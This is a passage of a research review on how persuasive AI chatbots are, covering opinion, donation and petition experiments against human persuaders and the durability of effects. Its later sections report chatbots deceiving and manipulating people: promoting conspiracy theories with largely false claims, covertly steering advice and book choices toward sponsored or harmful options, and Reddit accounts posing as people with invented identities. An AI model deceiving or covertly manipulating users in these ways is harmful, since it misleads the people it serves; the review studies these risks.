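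Sample size probably matters too. Suppose 300 people talk with a personalised chatbot and 300 with an ordinary one, and their final opinions, adjusted for where they started, have a standard deviation of 15 points. The standard error of the difference between the groups is then about 1.2 points, so only a difference of at least 2.4 points would be significant. If the true gain is 0.43 points, any study of this size that finds a significant benefit overstates the gain more than fivefold. Researchers would need about 19,000 people in each group to detect a gain of 0.43 points reliably.

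None of these studies gave a model months of conversations about someone's work, health and relationships, which an everyday assistant may have. The 0.43-point result applies to models that had only a short profile of a stranger and one political conversation with them.

### Publication bias in AI persuasion research

Publication bias, a concern raised by the research on nudges, is unlikely to have inflated the basic finding that a conversation with a chatbot moves opinions in a survey. In the first experiment, GPT-4o's effect was 8.4 points with a standard error of 0.26, or 32 standard errors from zero. If a much smaller study tested for an effect of that size, with 100 people in each group and the same standard deviation of 15, its standard error would be 2.1 points and it would have about a 98% chance of a significant result. When nearly every study gets a significant result, journals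 have few null results to reject, so the published average stays close to the truth.

Comparisons between two kinds of persuasion, such as personalised and general messages or AI and human persuaders, are much more vulnerable because the differences are smaller. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel, 2025) combined 12 estimates comparing AI with human persuaders, from seven studies with 17,422 participants. The two were about equally effective. The standardised difference, Hedges' g (a version of d corrected for small samples), was 0.02, with an interval from −0.05 to 0.09.

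The meta-analysis compared AI with humans rather than with no message, so this figure doesn't show that AI barely persuades. In one of its seven studies, the 2025 research on tuition fees, the chatbot and the human's video each moved opinion by about 9 scale points, with practically no difference between them.

The average is also an outdated comparison of AI with humans. The search for studies ended in May 2025, five of the 12 estimates were for GPT-3 or GPT-3.5, and seven were for static messages instead of conversations.

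Hölbling and colleagues found signs of small-study effects with Egger's test (p = 0.018), the same test of funnel asymmetry that researchers applied to nudges. A second method, which looks for gaps in the funnel and fills them in, found no missing studies. Twelve estimates are too few to settle the matter. They also came from very different experiments, including quizzes, vaccination messages and political debates, so the smaller studies may have had different results because they tested different things.

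Taherinezhad, Maier and colleagues (2026), in *AutoSynthesis*, repeated the analysis with an AI system that finds studies, extracts their results and combines them. This produced a larger advantage for AI, 0.14 (0.06 to 0.23), from 20 estimates in eight studies. Egger's test again showed small-study effects (p = 0.006). The new estimate isn't clearly better, because the system missed two of the original seven studies and included one that measured which messages people preferred rather than whether the messages persuaded them.

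Neither analysis corrects its average for publication bias. There seems to be no bias-corrected estimate yet for any kind of AI persuasion, and no pooled estimate of AI's effect compared with no message. The 2025 study by Hackenburg and colleagues comes closest to the nudge units' complete records, because it reported every model it tested, including one whose effect was barely distinguishable from zero. But the nudge units ran their trials in real settings, on people who had not volunteered. Reporting every survey experiment removes the bias from selective publication, but it doesn't remove the difference between paid participants and everyone else.

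## Chatbots against expert persuaders, on opinions, petitions and donations

The meta-analysis that found AI and humans about equally persuasive relied largely on old models and fixed messages. Hackenburg and colleagues (2026) compared newer models with some of the most skilled human persuaders they could hire, in four preregistered experiments with 18,978 conversations. AI moved political opinions by about 14 scale points, and the best group of humans moved them by 9.7.

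Most of this change did not last. When the researchers questioned participants again in September 2026, a median of ten months after the conversations, AI's effect had fallen to 1.9 points and the human persuaders' effect to 0.4, which is indistinguishable from zero.

The fourth experiment measured donations to charity instead of opinions, and a separate study measured signatures on real petitions. AI had sizable effects on both, but the conversations that changed opinions most did not produce the most signatures.

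### Five groups of human persuaders

In the first three experiments, participants from Prolific rated a British policy position, such as raising the state pension age or keeping the monarchy. They then exchanged typed messages with a partner who argued for it, and rated it again. Nobody told them whether the partner was a human or an AI. A control group chatted with GPT-4o about a non-political topic.

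| Persuaders | Selection and preparation | Effect in scale points (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| 132 random laypeople | Prolific workers, no preparation | 4.7 (3.3 to 6.1) |
| 19 professional canvassers | About 10,000 career conversations each, a week's notice of the issues | 6.9 (5.4 to 8.5) |
| 87 tournament winners | Roughly the top tenth of 1,154 entrants | 7.2 (5.8 to 8.7) |
| 56 elite debaters | At least semi-finalists in a major international competition, 8 hours of paid research | 8.3 (6.8 to 9.7) |
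| 43 of the same debaters after coaching | 8 more hours, with a tool built around the AI | 9.7 (7.7 to 11.8) |
| AI | Models told to use facts and evidence | 13.9 |

The AI figure comes from the first two experiments. Including the third, with the canvassers, lowers it to 12.9.

The human persuaders had good financial reasons to try hard. Canvassers earned £140 an hour, and the best performers in every group except the random laypeople won prizes of up to £1,000. Debaters and tournament winners also earned a bonus for each conversation, based on how they did relative to the AI. The tournament ran for three weeks and included 9,475 conversations. Selection and training helped, but the gap between random laypeople and elite debaters (3.6 points) was smaller than the gap between the debaters and the AI.

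Even the best individual persuaders do not seem to match the AI. Hackenburg and colleagues made 318 estimates for individual persuaders, counting the coached debaters twice. None was above the AI's average, and the highest was 9.9 points. These estimates are cautious because a debater held only about 18 conversations in the first experiment, so the statistical model pulled each person's result towards the group's average. Without that adjustment, three of the 318 were significantly above the AI, but chance alone would have produced about 16 if every human had been exactly as good as the AI.

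AI's lead was largest among people who initially disagreed with the position. It was 8.7 points for a participant at the 25th percentile of initial agreement and 3.7 for one at the 75th, partly because people who already agree have less room to move. In the first two experiments, participants were less likely to drop out of conversations with AI than with humans, which could have distorted the comparison. AI was still ahead when the researchers recalculated the results under the assumptions least favourable to AI about who had left.

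### Ten months later

The researchers invited everyone back, and 2,782 people, about 40% of the original participants, rated the positions they had discussed, without having another conversation. AI's effect fell from 12.9 to 1.9 points and the human effect from 7.3 to 0.4, so AI's lead shrank from 5.6 to 1.5 points.

About a seventh of AI's effect remained. In the 2025 experiments with GPT-4o, around 40% remained after one month. At that monthly rate, an effect of 12.9 points would shrink to about a thousandth of a point after ten months. The two studies used different models and issues, but together they suggest that most of the loss comes early and the rest of the effect fades slowly.

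It is less clear that AI persuasion lasts better than human persuasion. If the human effect had also shrunk to a seventh of its original size, it would have been about 1 point, which a survey of this size probably could not distinguish from the measured 0.4. The researchers did not preregister the follow-up, and the 60% of participants who didn't answer it may have kept more or less of the effect than those who did.

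With the standard deviation of 30 used earlier, 1.9 scale points is a d of about 0.06, which is small but not much smaller than the lasting effects of deep canvassing. How much the decay matters depends on the persuader's goal. A campaign that reaches voters two weeks before an election doesn't need the effect to last until the following summer. Someone who wants to change a population's beliefs permanently would get little from one conversation per person, and would have to find out whether repeated conversations help.

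### Whether participants were pleasing the researchers

Participants who rate a policy, listen to 14 minutes of argument for it and then rate it again can easily guess what the researchers are looking for, and some may raise their rating to be helpful. Psychologists call this an experimenter demand effect. A control group that chats about something else does not remove it, because people in that group hear no argument for the policy and so have no such cue to raise their ratings.

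Mummolo and Peterson (2018), in *Demand Effects in Survey Experiments*, tested for this problem by repeating five well-known political science experiments with more than 12,000 people and telling some of them the hypothesis. On average, this did not change the results. Neither did offering people money to confirm the hypothesis, although the money had an effect in some of the individual experiments. Mummolo and Peterson point out that an online survey has no experimenter in the room whose expectations participants could pick up on, and that each person sees only one version of the experiment, which makes its purpose harder to guess. The second point applies less well to persuasion experiments, whose purpose is fairly obvious from any version.

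In *Measuring and Bounding Experimenter Demand*, De Quidt, Haushofer and Roth (2018) estimated how large the distortion could be by changing what participants in 11 standard tasks believed the researchers wanted. Their bounds averaged 0.13 standard deviations, or about 4 points on a scale with a standard deviation of 30. A distortion of that size could account for most of the random laypeople's effect, but not for an effect of 13.9 points.

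Later work is also reassuring. *No Evidence of Experimenter Demand Effects in Three Online Psychology Experiments* reports preregistered tests with 2,254 people, and a review by de Quidt, Vesterlund and Wilson (2026), *How Serious Are Experimenter Demand Effects?*, concludes that their potential impact is limited. None of these tests seems to have involved a long conversation with a persuader, so they are good but indirect evidence about demand effects in chatbot studies.

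Participants' wish to please is less able to explain the AI's lead over humans than its total effect. Both groups had a persuasive conversation, answered the same questions and did not know whether their partner was an AI or a human, so a wish to please should have raised both results by similar amounts. It could favour the AI only if participants felt more obliged to reward a fuller argument.

The follow-up survey came months later and involved no persuader, so people who had agreed only to be helpful would have had little reason to do so again. The 1.9 points that remained are therefore probably a real change of opinion, unless people remembered their earlier answers and wanted to look consistent. The other 11 points could also have been real changes of opinion that faded, as those produced by the Texas television advertisements did within a week.

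### Speed, length and the number of claims

During coaching, the debaters could talk with the AI that had beaten them, read its prompt and see how far each of their own conversations had moved the other person. They could also look up what the AI would have written at any point in those conversations. Afterwards they wrote 19% more words per message and made 54% more checkable claims. But their persuasiveness rose by only 1.0 points (interval −0.5 to 2.5), and the AI was still 4.1 points ahead.

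The AI's lead disappeared when the researchers limited the speed and length of its replies. Normally it sent 294 words per reply almost instantly, while the debaters had averaged 54 words and taken about 95 seconds. In the second experiment, the researchers randomly matched some participants with an AI that took about 92 seconds to reply and wrote about 51 words.

Models follow word limits only loosely, so the researchers reset the target each day to bring the overall average to 51 words. If a model had averaged 60 words over the first 40% of its conversations, its target for the rest would be (51 − 0.4 × 60) ÷ 0.6, or 45 words.

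The restricted AI and the coached debaters were equally persuasive (a difference of 0.0 points, with an interval from −1.7 to 1.6). The unrestricted AI was 4.2 points more persuasive than the restricted one.

Because the researchers assigned the restriction at random, this is strong evidence that AI's lead over the debaters depends on speed and length. It doesn't show which matters more, since both changed at once, or why they matter. Participants may have lost interest while they waited, or taken a long reply as a sign of expertise.

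Hackenburg and colleagues think the main reason is that long, fast replies leave room for more facts. The unrestricted AI made about 37 checkable claims per conversation and the restricted one about 12. Under the restriction, participants' ratings of how strong the arguments were and how much they had learned each fell by about 12 points on a 100-point scale, while ratings of how much they enjoyed the conversation and how well they felt understood fell by only 6 or 7.

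Groups of human and AI persuaders that made more claims on average also tended to be more persuasive. On a logarithmic scale, where each doubling counts equally, the average number of claims accounted for 89% of the differences in persuasion between groups.

As in the 2025 experiments, this correlation does not prove that the claims themselves persuaded people, because groups that made more claims also tended to write more. And a correlation between 13 group averages is weak evidence of whether adding a fact to a particular conversation would make it more persuasive.

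One comparison doesn't fit the explanation very well. Coaching added 1.6 claims per conversation, and if that was a 54% increase, the debaters went from about 3 claims to 4.6. The restricted AI made more than twice as many claims as the coached debaters, in messages of similar length, but did no better than they did. A straight line on the logarithmic scale between the coached debaters and the unrestricted AI would put the restricted AI nearly 2 points ahead of the debaters.

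When the researchers compared humans and AI that made the same number of claims, humans were 1.4 points more persuasive, although the interval (−0.1 to 3.0) just includes zero. So the debaters may have chosen better arguments, or expressed them better, but lost because they could not type enough of them.

### Donations from a £1 bonus

For the fourth experiment, Hackenburg and colleagues hired 18 canvassers from AppcoUK, a British fundraising firm that had worked for Save the Children for seven years. The canvassers and Claude Opus 4.6 each tried to persuade participants to give the charity some of a £1 bonus. The researchers told Claude to use concrete information about what individual donations achieve.

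Compared with the control group, the AI raised the average donation by 21.3% of the bonus, or about 21 pence, and the canvassers by 6.6%. The June version of the paper gave lower figures, 17.2% and 6.4%. In that version, the share of people who donated was 6 percentage points higher with the AI than with the canvassers, and those who donated gave about 13 pence more.

It is not clear why the AI was better at this. Participants rated it above the canvassers on all seven persuasion techniques the researchers asked about, including stirring emotions and getting people to make a specific plan, even though its instructions mentioned only one of them. But people who have just decided to give generously may rate everything about their partner more highly, so these ratings are weak evidence about the cause.

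About four and a half months later, the same people received a new £1 bonus and could again donate some of it. The researchers found no detectable difference in donations between those who had talked with the AI and those who had talked with a canvasser. If the AI had turned people into regular supporters of the charity, it had not done so in numbers that the survey could detect. That may not matter for a single payment, since the charity keeps the money even if the donor's enthusiasm fades, as does a fraudster who needs only one transfer.

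### Signatures on real petitions

In *Artificial Intelligence Can Persuade People to Take Political Actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) ran two preregistered experiments with 14,779 UK adults to test whether chatbots could get people to sign petitions on subjects such as nuclear disarmament, facial recognition and the treatment of pigs. Participants talked for about seven minutes with a model instructed to persuade them without revealing that aim, while a control group talked about something unrelated.

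The petitions were real. Participants counted as having signed only if they opened a separate web page, entered a name and email address, agreed to receive updates from the organisation behind the petition, and submitted the form. They could stop at any point.

In the first experiment, the conversation raised the share of people who signed a petition by 12.8 percentage points. In the second, which used newer models and different prompts, the increase was 19.7 points. Both figures measure behavior, so they can go directly into the formula for people changed.

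The effects on other actions were smaller or less consistent. In the first experiment, participants gave the organisation an extra 4.9% of a bonus worth between 50p and £4. They could also raise money for it by clicking on the screen up to 100 times, and the conversation added 2.3 clicks. This increase was not statistically significant when one petition, about child poverty, was excluded.

Part of the effect on signing may have little to do with skilful persuasion. The control group never discussed the petition, so the comparison includes the effect of hearing about it and being asked to sign. The experiments did not test how many people would sign after reading a short request. In the second experiment, eight quite different strategies raised signing by 16.2 to 23.7 points, which would make sense if much of the effect came from something they had in common.

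### Why opinions and actions came apart

Both petition experiments also measured how much people supported the petition. The chatbot's effect on support was only weakly correlated with its effect on signatures. The correlation was 0.05 across the 15 combinations of model and prompt in the first experiment, and 0.18 across the eight strategies in the second. If changing someone's opinion is what leads them to act, the versions of the chatbot that changed opinions most should also have produced the most signatures.

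Both correlations are imprecise because they are based on so few points. The correlation of 0.05, from 15 points, has a 95% interval of about −0.5 to 0.5, and the correlation of 0.18, from eight points, has a 95% interval of about −0.6 to 0.8. The first experiment's results rule out a very strong correlation, but neither experiment's results rule out a moderate one.

In the first experiment, prompting the chatbot to give information about the issue raised support for the petition by 0.20 standard deviations, compared with 0.07 for a set of randomly chosen prompts. But it raised the signing rate by 12 percentage points, compared with 13 for the random prompts. In the second experiment, the same kind of prompt was among the best at changing opinions and the worst at getting signatures.

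Providing information had a large effect on signing (16.2 points), but no special advantage over other strategies. The most successful strategy let the model choose among all the techniques (23.7 points), followed by helping people plan when and how they would sign (21.2) and leading them through a series of small commitments (20.6). Participants' reports of how much they had learned correlated strongly with the effect on opinions (0.87 and 0.85 in the two experiments) but not with the effect on signing (−0.15 and −0.16).

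A likely explanation is that the two effects occur in different people. Hackenburg and colleagues found that opinions changed mainly among participants who had not supported the petition beforehand, while the effect on signing was concentrated among those who had. Suppose one person starts at 35 on a 100-point scale of support and another at 85. A well-informed argument might move the first person to 45. That is a large change, but someone who is still mildly opposed won't sign. The second person's opinion has little room to rise, and they learn nothing decisive. But they may never have come across the petition, or never got round to signing one, in which case a conversation that ends with a request and a plan is enough.

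Political scientists make a similar distinction between persuading opponents and mobilising supporters. This part of the analysis was exploratory and needs confirmation, but the researchers checked that the finding was not just due to supporters being near the top of the opinion scale.

If this is right, studies that measure only opinions can overstate an argument's effect on behaviour and miss its effect on people who already agree. A group that wants more protesters, donors or volunteers may gain more from a chatbot that talks to its sympathisers than from one that argues with its opponents. Votes for a candidate are harder to gain this way, because many sympathisers will vote for the candidate anyway.

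The gap between opinion and action also means that results about which techniques change opinions may not apply to actions. The findings that packing a conversation with facts works best and that personalisation adds little both come from studies of opinions. In the expert-persuader study, however, AI beat professional canvassers on both outcomes, by about 6 scale points on opinions and by a wide margin on donations, although with different instructions for each.

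### Strangers, typed messages and small sums

All of these experiments paid people about £12 an hour to take part, so none tested how well a persuader can get someone's attention. Simon thinks this is harder than persuading people once they are listening, and professional canvassers spend much of their working time on it.

The format also suited the AI. Hackenburg and colleagues disabled copying and pasting so that nobody could use AI-written text, and human persuaders could not start typing until their partner had replied. A campaign worker or salesperson who answers messages for a living can paste in prepared arguments, which would recover some of the speed the debaters lacked. AI might lose much of its advantage in spoken conversation, where a listener cannot skim 294 words in a few seconds, but it might not, since a voice can persuade for reasons unrelated to how many facts it delivers.

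The persuaders and participants were also strangers to each other. People often get political messages from friends and medical advice from a doctor they know, and a person they trust can be unusually persuasive. An AI that persuades better than a stranger in a 14-minute exchange would not necessarily persuade better than a participant's friend or doctor. The results could also understate how persuasive an assistant would be after someone has used it every day for a year, if people come to trust it in a similar way.

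Finally, the actions required little of participants. People who gave to Save the Children through AppcoUK's real campaigns donated about £36.50 on average, while participants in the experiment could give at most £1, from money they had just received. Linch argues that the study overstates its donation result for this reason. Giving more weight to the apparent lack of AI persuasion outside experiments, Linch estimates that current systems are somewhere between a median person and a median professional at persuasion in the broad sense.

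That estimate covers far more than typed argument, so it does not contradict the experiments. AI is clearly more persuasive than the professionals tested so far in typed conversations with willing strangers about a policy or a small donation. Nobody has yet run a comparable experiment on a large donation, a vote or a decision that could lead to someone losing their job.

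## Deception and manipulation by chatbots

The chatbots in the large opinion experiments made many false claims, but mostly as a by-product of trying to persuade. Other researchers have tested chatbots that deceive people on purpose, hide their goals or exploit fears. These chatbots can be very effective, but most of their effect seems to come from arguing for a goal, and manipulative tactics have added less than one might expect.

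### Conspiracy theories

In 2024 Thomas Costello, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand reported that talking with a chatbot durably reduced people's belief in conspiracy theories. The chatbot had only argued against the theories, so nobody knew whether it would have done as well arguing for them. One hopeful explanation for its success was that it had argued for the truth.

In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026), 3,996 Americans named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about and rated their belief in it from 0 to 100. A chatbot was then randomly assigned to argue for or against the theory. In most of the experiments, its instructions allowed it to lie.

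A version of GPT-4o without safeguards raised belief by 13.6 points when it argued for the theory and lowered it by 12.1 points when it argued against. The ordinary version raised belief by 11.9 points and lowered it by 12.9, so OpenAI's safeguards did little to stop it from promoting falsehoods. For both versions, the difference between raising and lowering belief was not statistically significant, so on average the chatbot was not detectably more persuasive when it argued for the truth. Large changes, however, were more common when it did. In the experiment without safeguards, 16% of people who heard the case against a theory moved by at least 40 points, compared with 7% of those who heard the case for it.

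These experiments had no control group without persuasion, so the only randomised comparison is between the two directions of persuasion, which differed by about 26 points. Dividing that gap into a rise and a fall assumes that belief would otherwise have stayed the same, an assumption that earlier experiments with this method support. Participants also started near the middle of the scale, at 55 on average, so the results may not apply to committed believers or firm sceptics.

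### Requiring the chatbot to be accurate

In another experiment, Costello and colleagues told the ordinary GPT-4o to use only accurate and truthful arguments. It still lowered belief in a theory by 11.0 points when arguing against it, but raised belief by only 4.6 points when arguing for it. When it argued for a theory, 5.9% of its checkable claims were false, down from 22.8% without the instruction.

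Part of the drop occurred because the chatbot failed to promote a theory in 15% of the conversations where it was supposed to, and often argued against it instead. In the rest, its effect was 64% as large as without the rule. A chatbot can therefore mislead people even when most of its statements are true.

The accuracy rule suggests that lies help a chatbot argue for a false conclusion, probably because few true facts support one. But more lies did not mean more persuasion in a comparison of newer models. Claude Opus 4.6 raised belief in the theories by 23 points, and 41% of its claims were false. Grok 4 raised it by 21 points with 82% false claims, and Gemini 3 Pro by 16 points with 89%. The models differ in many other ways, so this is weak evidence, but it fits the study of 77,000 people, in which extra falsehoods did not make chatbots more persuasive. GPT-5.2 usually refused to promote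 the theories or argued against them, and belief fell by 14 points.

### Corrections and sharing

After hearing the case for a theory, participants had another conversation, in which a chatbot told them they had been misled and rebutted the false claims. In the experiment without safeguards, belief fell by 19.2 points, leaving it 5.8 points lower than before the experiment.

This correction was close to ideal because it came immediately and addressed the specific claims each person had just heard. Someone deceived by a chatbot at home may never get a correction, or may get one months later from a source they distrust. Participants who have just learned that the researchers misled them also know which answer the researchers expect.

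False beliefs also spread less readily than the belief scores suggest. In the experiment with newer models, participants wrote a mock social media post about their theory before and after the conversation, and rated how likely they would be to share it. The conversation reduced the share who would post in support of the theory by 24 percentage points when the chatbot argued against it, and raised that share by about 9 points when Claude or Grok argued for it. Neither increase was quite statistically significant.

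Costello and colleagues suggest that people are cautious about sharing something that may be false, partly because it could damage their reputation. Participants reported only what they intended to share, and none of them posted anything. Still, their answers are a reason not to assume that people will spread a theory once a chatbot has made them half-believe it.

### Advisers with a hidden aim

A chatbot can also manipulate people by posing as a neutral adviser. In *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation* (2025), Sabour, Liu and colleagues gave 233 people hypothetical problems, such as choosing a fitness tracker or dealing with criticism at work. Each problem had one good option and three harmful ones. Participants discussed it with a version of GPT-4o that tried to help, one that secretly pushed a harmful option, or one that did the same using a list of manipulation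 tactics from psychology.

In the emotional problems, people switched to a harmful option in 42% of cases with the manipulative chatbot and 13% with the helpful one. In the financial problems, the rates were 61% and 28%, although the paper's abstract gives 62% and 36%. The list of tactics made no difference.

These gaps are too large to be due to chance, but they are a poor guide to real decisions. The products had no names, nobody spent any money, and the problems belonged to an imaginary user. The gaps also partly reflect good advice from the helpful chatbot, which moved many people to the best option. With only about 39 people in each group, the experiment could easily have missed a 10-point benefit from the tactics.

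Google DeepMind ran a much larger test of the same question with Gemini 3 Pro. In *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026) studied 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India, who considered a public policy, two investment funds or two food supplements. Two versions of the chatbot had covert goals. One was instructed not to deceive, and the other was instructed to use manipulative tactics, such as appeals to fear and guilt. The control group read cards that also favoured one side, so the experiment measures the chatbot's effect relative to a fixed message, not its whole effect.

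The table shows the percentage of participants who did each thing, calculated from the paper's counts. The first three rows include only people who started on the other side.

| Outcome | Cards | Chatbot with a covert goal | Chatbot told to manipulate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Changed sides on a policy | 31 | 46 | 49 |
| Changed preferred fund | 35 | 62 | 65 |
| Changed preferred supplement | 46 | 41 | 55 |
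| Gave some of a bonus to a campaign group | 12 | 15 | 15 |
| Invested some of a bonus | 52 | 60 | 62 |
| Spent some of a bonus on a supplement trial | 10 | 10 | 11 |

The chatbot had large effects on people's preferences, but smaller ones on what they did with their money. Akbulut and colleagues compared the two chatbots on 12 outcomes, including these six, and found no significant difference on nine of them. But the manipulative chatbot was at least slightly ahead on all 12, so manipulation may well help slightly. Its biggest lead, on supplements, is hard to interpret because the other chatbot did so badly. Participants found the other chatbot repetitive and unhelpful on that topic, possibly because of Gemini's safeguards on health advice.

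The experiment also compared the manipulative chatbot with one that still used some manipulation. In the policy conversations, 30% of the manipulative chatbot's replies contained at least one of eight manipulative tactics, compared with 9% of the other chatbot's. People changed their minds less often in conversations where the chatbot appealed to fear or guilt. Those tactics may put people off, or the chatbot may use them when someone is already resisting.

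The funds, supplements and campaign groups were invented, and the bonuses were worth a few pounds at most. But participants believed the money was real, which makes this better evidence than the hypothetical choices. Results in India usually differed from those in the other two countries, so these averages may not hold elsewhere.

Experiments can also be too small to be worth interpreting. *Tailored Truths* (Timm, Talele and Haimes, 2025) tested personalised arguments and invented statistics, both very relevant to manipulation by chatbots, but it had only 33 participants.

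### Covert product promotion

Companies have an obvious reason to give a shopping assistant a hidden aim. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) asked 2,012 American e-book readers to choose a book from a large catalogue. The researchers had secretly marked a random fifth of the books as sponsored, so about 20% of people would have chosen a sponsored book if promotion had no effect.

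| How participants saw the sponsored books | Chose a sponsored book |
|---|---|
| At the top of ordinary search results | 22.4% |
| First in a chatbot's list, with neutral descriptions | 26.8% |
| Promoted by a chatbot | 61.2% |
| Promoted by a chatbot, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% |
| Promoted by a chatbot told to hide its aim | 40.7% |

Switching from search to a chatbot made little difference unless the chatbot was promoting sponsored books. It rarely lied. It mostly praised those books at length and gave the others short, flat descriptions with caveats. Only 22% of people said they had noticed any bias.

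When the chatbot had to hide its aim, it toned all this down and its sales fell by about a third. Secrecy therefore makes a chatbot less persuasive, at least when it also has to avoid suspicion. This comparison is slightly less reliable than the others because the researchers tested the last two versions a few weeks after the first three.

With about 400 people in each group, chance cannot explain an effect this large, but the low stakes may explain it. Participants could take $1 instead of the book they chose, and around two thirds did, although the average book in the catalogue cost $7.40. People who care so little about a book are easy to steer towards another one. The same chatbot would probably have a smaller effect on someone choosing a car or a pension.

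Some of the evidence is observational. *From Prompt to Purchase* (2026) reports that users who had no recent contact with a brand searched for it and visited its website after an AI assistant mentioned it. These users may have become interested in the brand for other reasons during the same session, and the researchers did not observe any purchases.

### Warnings and disclosure

If hidden aims are the problem, the simplest remedy is to reveal them. Since 2 August 2026, the EU's AI Act has required chatbot providers to ensure that people know they are talking to an AI. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026), in *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, tested whether disclosure helps. They had 1,500 British adults discuss a policy with a persuasive chatbot and varied only what appeared on the screen around the conversation.

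Support for the policy rose by 12.6 points without any label and by 13.1 points with a prominent label identifying the chatbot as an AI. The label added no new information, since at least 98% of participants in every group realised they had talked with a chatbot. When participants also saw a statement that the chatbot had instructions to change their opinion, along with the instructions themselves, support rose by only 6.3 points. The researchers had picked policies on which chatbots were already known to be persuasive, so disclosing the instructions would probably reduce the shift by fewer points on a typical issue.

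General warnings about AI may also help people resist persuasion. In *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*, Orchinik and Rand (2026) showed some of their 3,208 American participants a short warning that people can instruct language models to persuade and that the models may present information selectively. They estimate that such warnings reduced the change in political attitudes by 48%, without significantly reducing trust in AI. Telling people which side the chatbot would take did not make the warning noticeably more effective.

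The 48% figure is uncertain because it depends on how the results are combined. When Orchinik and Rand combined the same results in points instead of percentages, the reduction was 2.1 points, about a quarter of the average change of 8.4 points without a warning. The two calculations probably differ because they weight the topics differently. Warnings seem to help, but it is safer to say that they reduce the change by a quarter to a half.

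The "Sponsored" labels in the book experiment had a smaller effect, a statistically insignificant reduction of 5.7 percentage points. Those labels identified the promoted books but didn't explain that the chatbot would talk down the others. Shoppers also had to pick a book, whereas someone who distrusts a political argument can keep their old opinion.

Disclosure depends on the chatbot operator's honesty, so it could restrain a law-abiding company but not a scammer. A school or a bank could give a general warning without the scammer's cooperation. But participants in the two experiments read such warnings just before the conversation, and neither experiment tested whether people would remember them weeks later. Warnings could also make people resist accurate information, including the kind that reduced belief in conspiracy theories.

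### The covert experiment on Reddit

All these participants knew they were in a study, but Reddit users did not when University of Zurich researchers ran undisclosed AI accounts on r/ChangeMyView from November 2024 to March 2025. On this forum, people post an opinion and invite others to argue against it. Posters who change their minds award a "delta" to the commenter who persuaded them.

*Can AI Change Your View?* (2025) reported that its AI comments earned deltas at three to six times the human rate, which was about 3% according to The Decoder's *Researchers used AI to manipulate Reddit users, scrapped study after backlash*. Comments tailored to the poster's inferred age, gender and politics succeeded 18% of the time, and generic ones 17%. The forum's moderators made the experiment public in April 2025, and critics objected that nobody had consented to it. Retraction Watch's *Experiment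 using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025) reported that the lead researcher received a formal warning.

The apparent advantage over humans is weak evidence of greater persuasive skill. The human rate was an average for ordinary users, who choose which posts to answer and may write only a line or two. For each post, the AI system drafted 16 replies and published the one that another model ranked highest. The study also did not randomly assign posts to humans and AI. The comparison therefore mixes persuasive skill with effort and the choice of posts.

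Missing data also make the success rate uncertain. The researchers commented on 1,061 posts but analysed only 478, because they dropped posts that were later deleted. If none of the deleted posts would have produced a delta, a success rate of 18% would fall to about 8%. That is still higher than the human rate of 3%, but the human rate might also change if the researchers calculated it the same way.

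Users also award deltas publicly, and may do so to reward a good point rather than because they have lastingly changed their minds. Pursuit's *We can’t tell if we’re being persuaded* criticised the study for not controlling for trolls and bots, and suggested the AI accounts may partly have been persuading other AI accounts.

A later analysis, *How Far Did They Go?* (Jaidka and Ahmed, 2026), used a language model to label 1,532 of the AI accounts' comments. In 43% of them the AI claimed an identity, such as a profession or a history of trauma, and in 65% it appealed to personal experience. An AI has no such identity or experience, so if the labels are right, deception was routine. The comments also cited outside sources and contradicted the poster much more often than human comments did in earlier studies of the forum.

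This analysis cannot show whether the deception worked, because the public data don't identify which version of the AI wrote each comment, and Jaidka and Ahmed did not test which tactics earned deltas. An honest AI that offered the same arguments might have done just as well.

### Fraud and companion chatbots

Average effects from brief conversations are least useful for assessing fraud and long relationships with companion chatbots. Ethical rules also keep the most vulnerable people and the most serious harms out of experiments. Sabour and colleagues excluded anyone who reported a mental or physical health condition. One of their harmful options is about as close as the randomised evidence here comes to fraud. It resembled an online scam, with a low price, few reviews and payment in advance, but no participant could lose money on it.

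Case reports describe much more serious harm. In 2024 the engineering firm Arup confirmed that an employee in Hong Kong had paid fraudsters about $25 million after a video call with AI-generated imitations of colleagues. The same year, the mother of a 14-year-old boy who had killed himself sued Character.AI, alleging that he had become dependent on one of its chatbots over several months.

Such cases show what is possible, but not how common it is or how much the AI contributed. The criminals in Hong Kong might have succeeded with forged emails, and nobody can observe what would have happened to the boy without the chatbot. A lawsuit also presents only one side's account.

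Experiments hint at who is most susceptible. Costello and colleagues estimated that the gap in belief between hearing the case for a conspiracy theory and hearing the case against it was 39 points for the most easily persuaded quarter of participants and 17.5 points for the least easily persuaded quarter. People who trusted AI more were easier to persuade, while frequent users of AI were harder. Age and politics made no reliable difference.

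The effect of a long relationship with a chatbot is therefore unclear. Someone could come to trust the chatbot more, or become more familiar with its habits and errors. The findings on trust and familiarity also reflect differences between people, not the effects of getting to know a chatbot. Akbulut and colleagues list companionship, romance and mental health among the settings that still need testing.

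A study would have to be very large to detect rare but serious harm from companion chatbots. Suppose one person in 1,000 comes to serious harm in a year without a companion chatbot, and two in 1,000 do with one. Researchers would need to follow about 23,500 people in each group for a year to have an 80% chance of detecting that difference. Among ten million users, the same increase would mean 10,000 more people harmed every year. Researchers have begun to study covert influence over weeks rather than minutes, but they have tested political arguments, not romance or fraud.

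## Chatbots as a campaign tool, from experiments to the 2026 US midterms

Votes are harder for a chatbot to change than policy opinions or shopping choices, because most voters already have opinions about the candidates and ordinary campaign contact barely changes their votes. In experiments, chatbots have changed some people's voting intentions, and newer ones have changed opinions on a policy more than a campaign advertisement did. American campaigns sent voters millions of AI-assisted text messages in 2026, but usually only 1% or 2% of recipients replied.

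### Conversations about candidates

*Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* (Lin, Czarnek and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments run before the 2024 US presidential election and the 2025 Canadian and Polish elections. Participants rated their preference between the two leading candidates from 0 to 100, exchanged three to five rounds of messages with a chatbot, and then rated the candidates again. The researchers chose at random which candidate the chatbot argued for. A fourth experiment was about a Massachusetts ballot measure. About 6,500 people took part in the four experiments.

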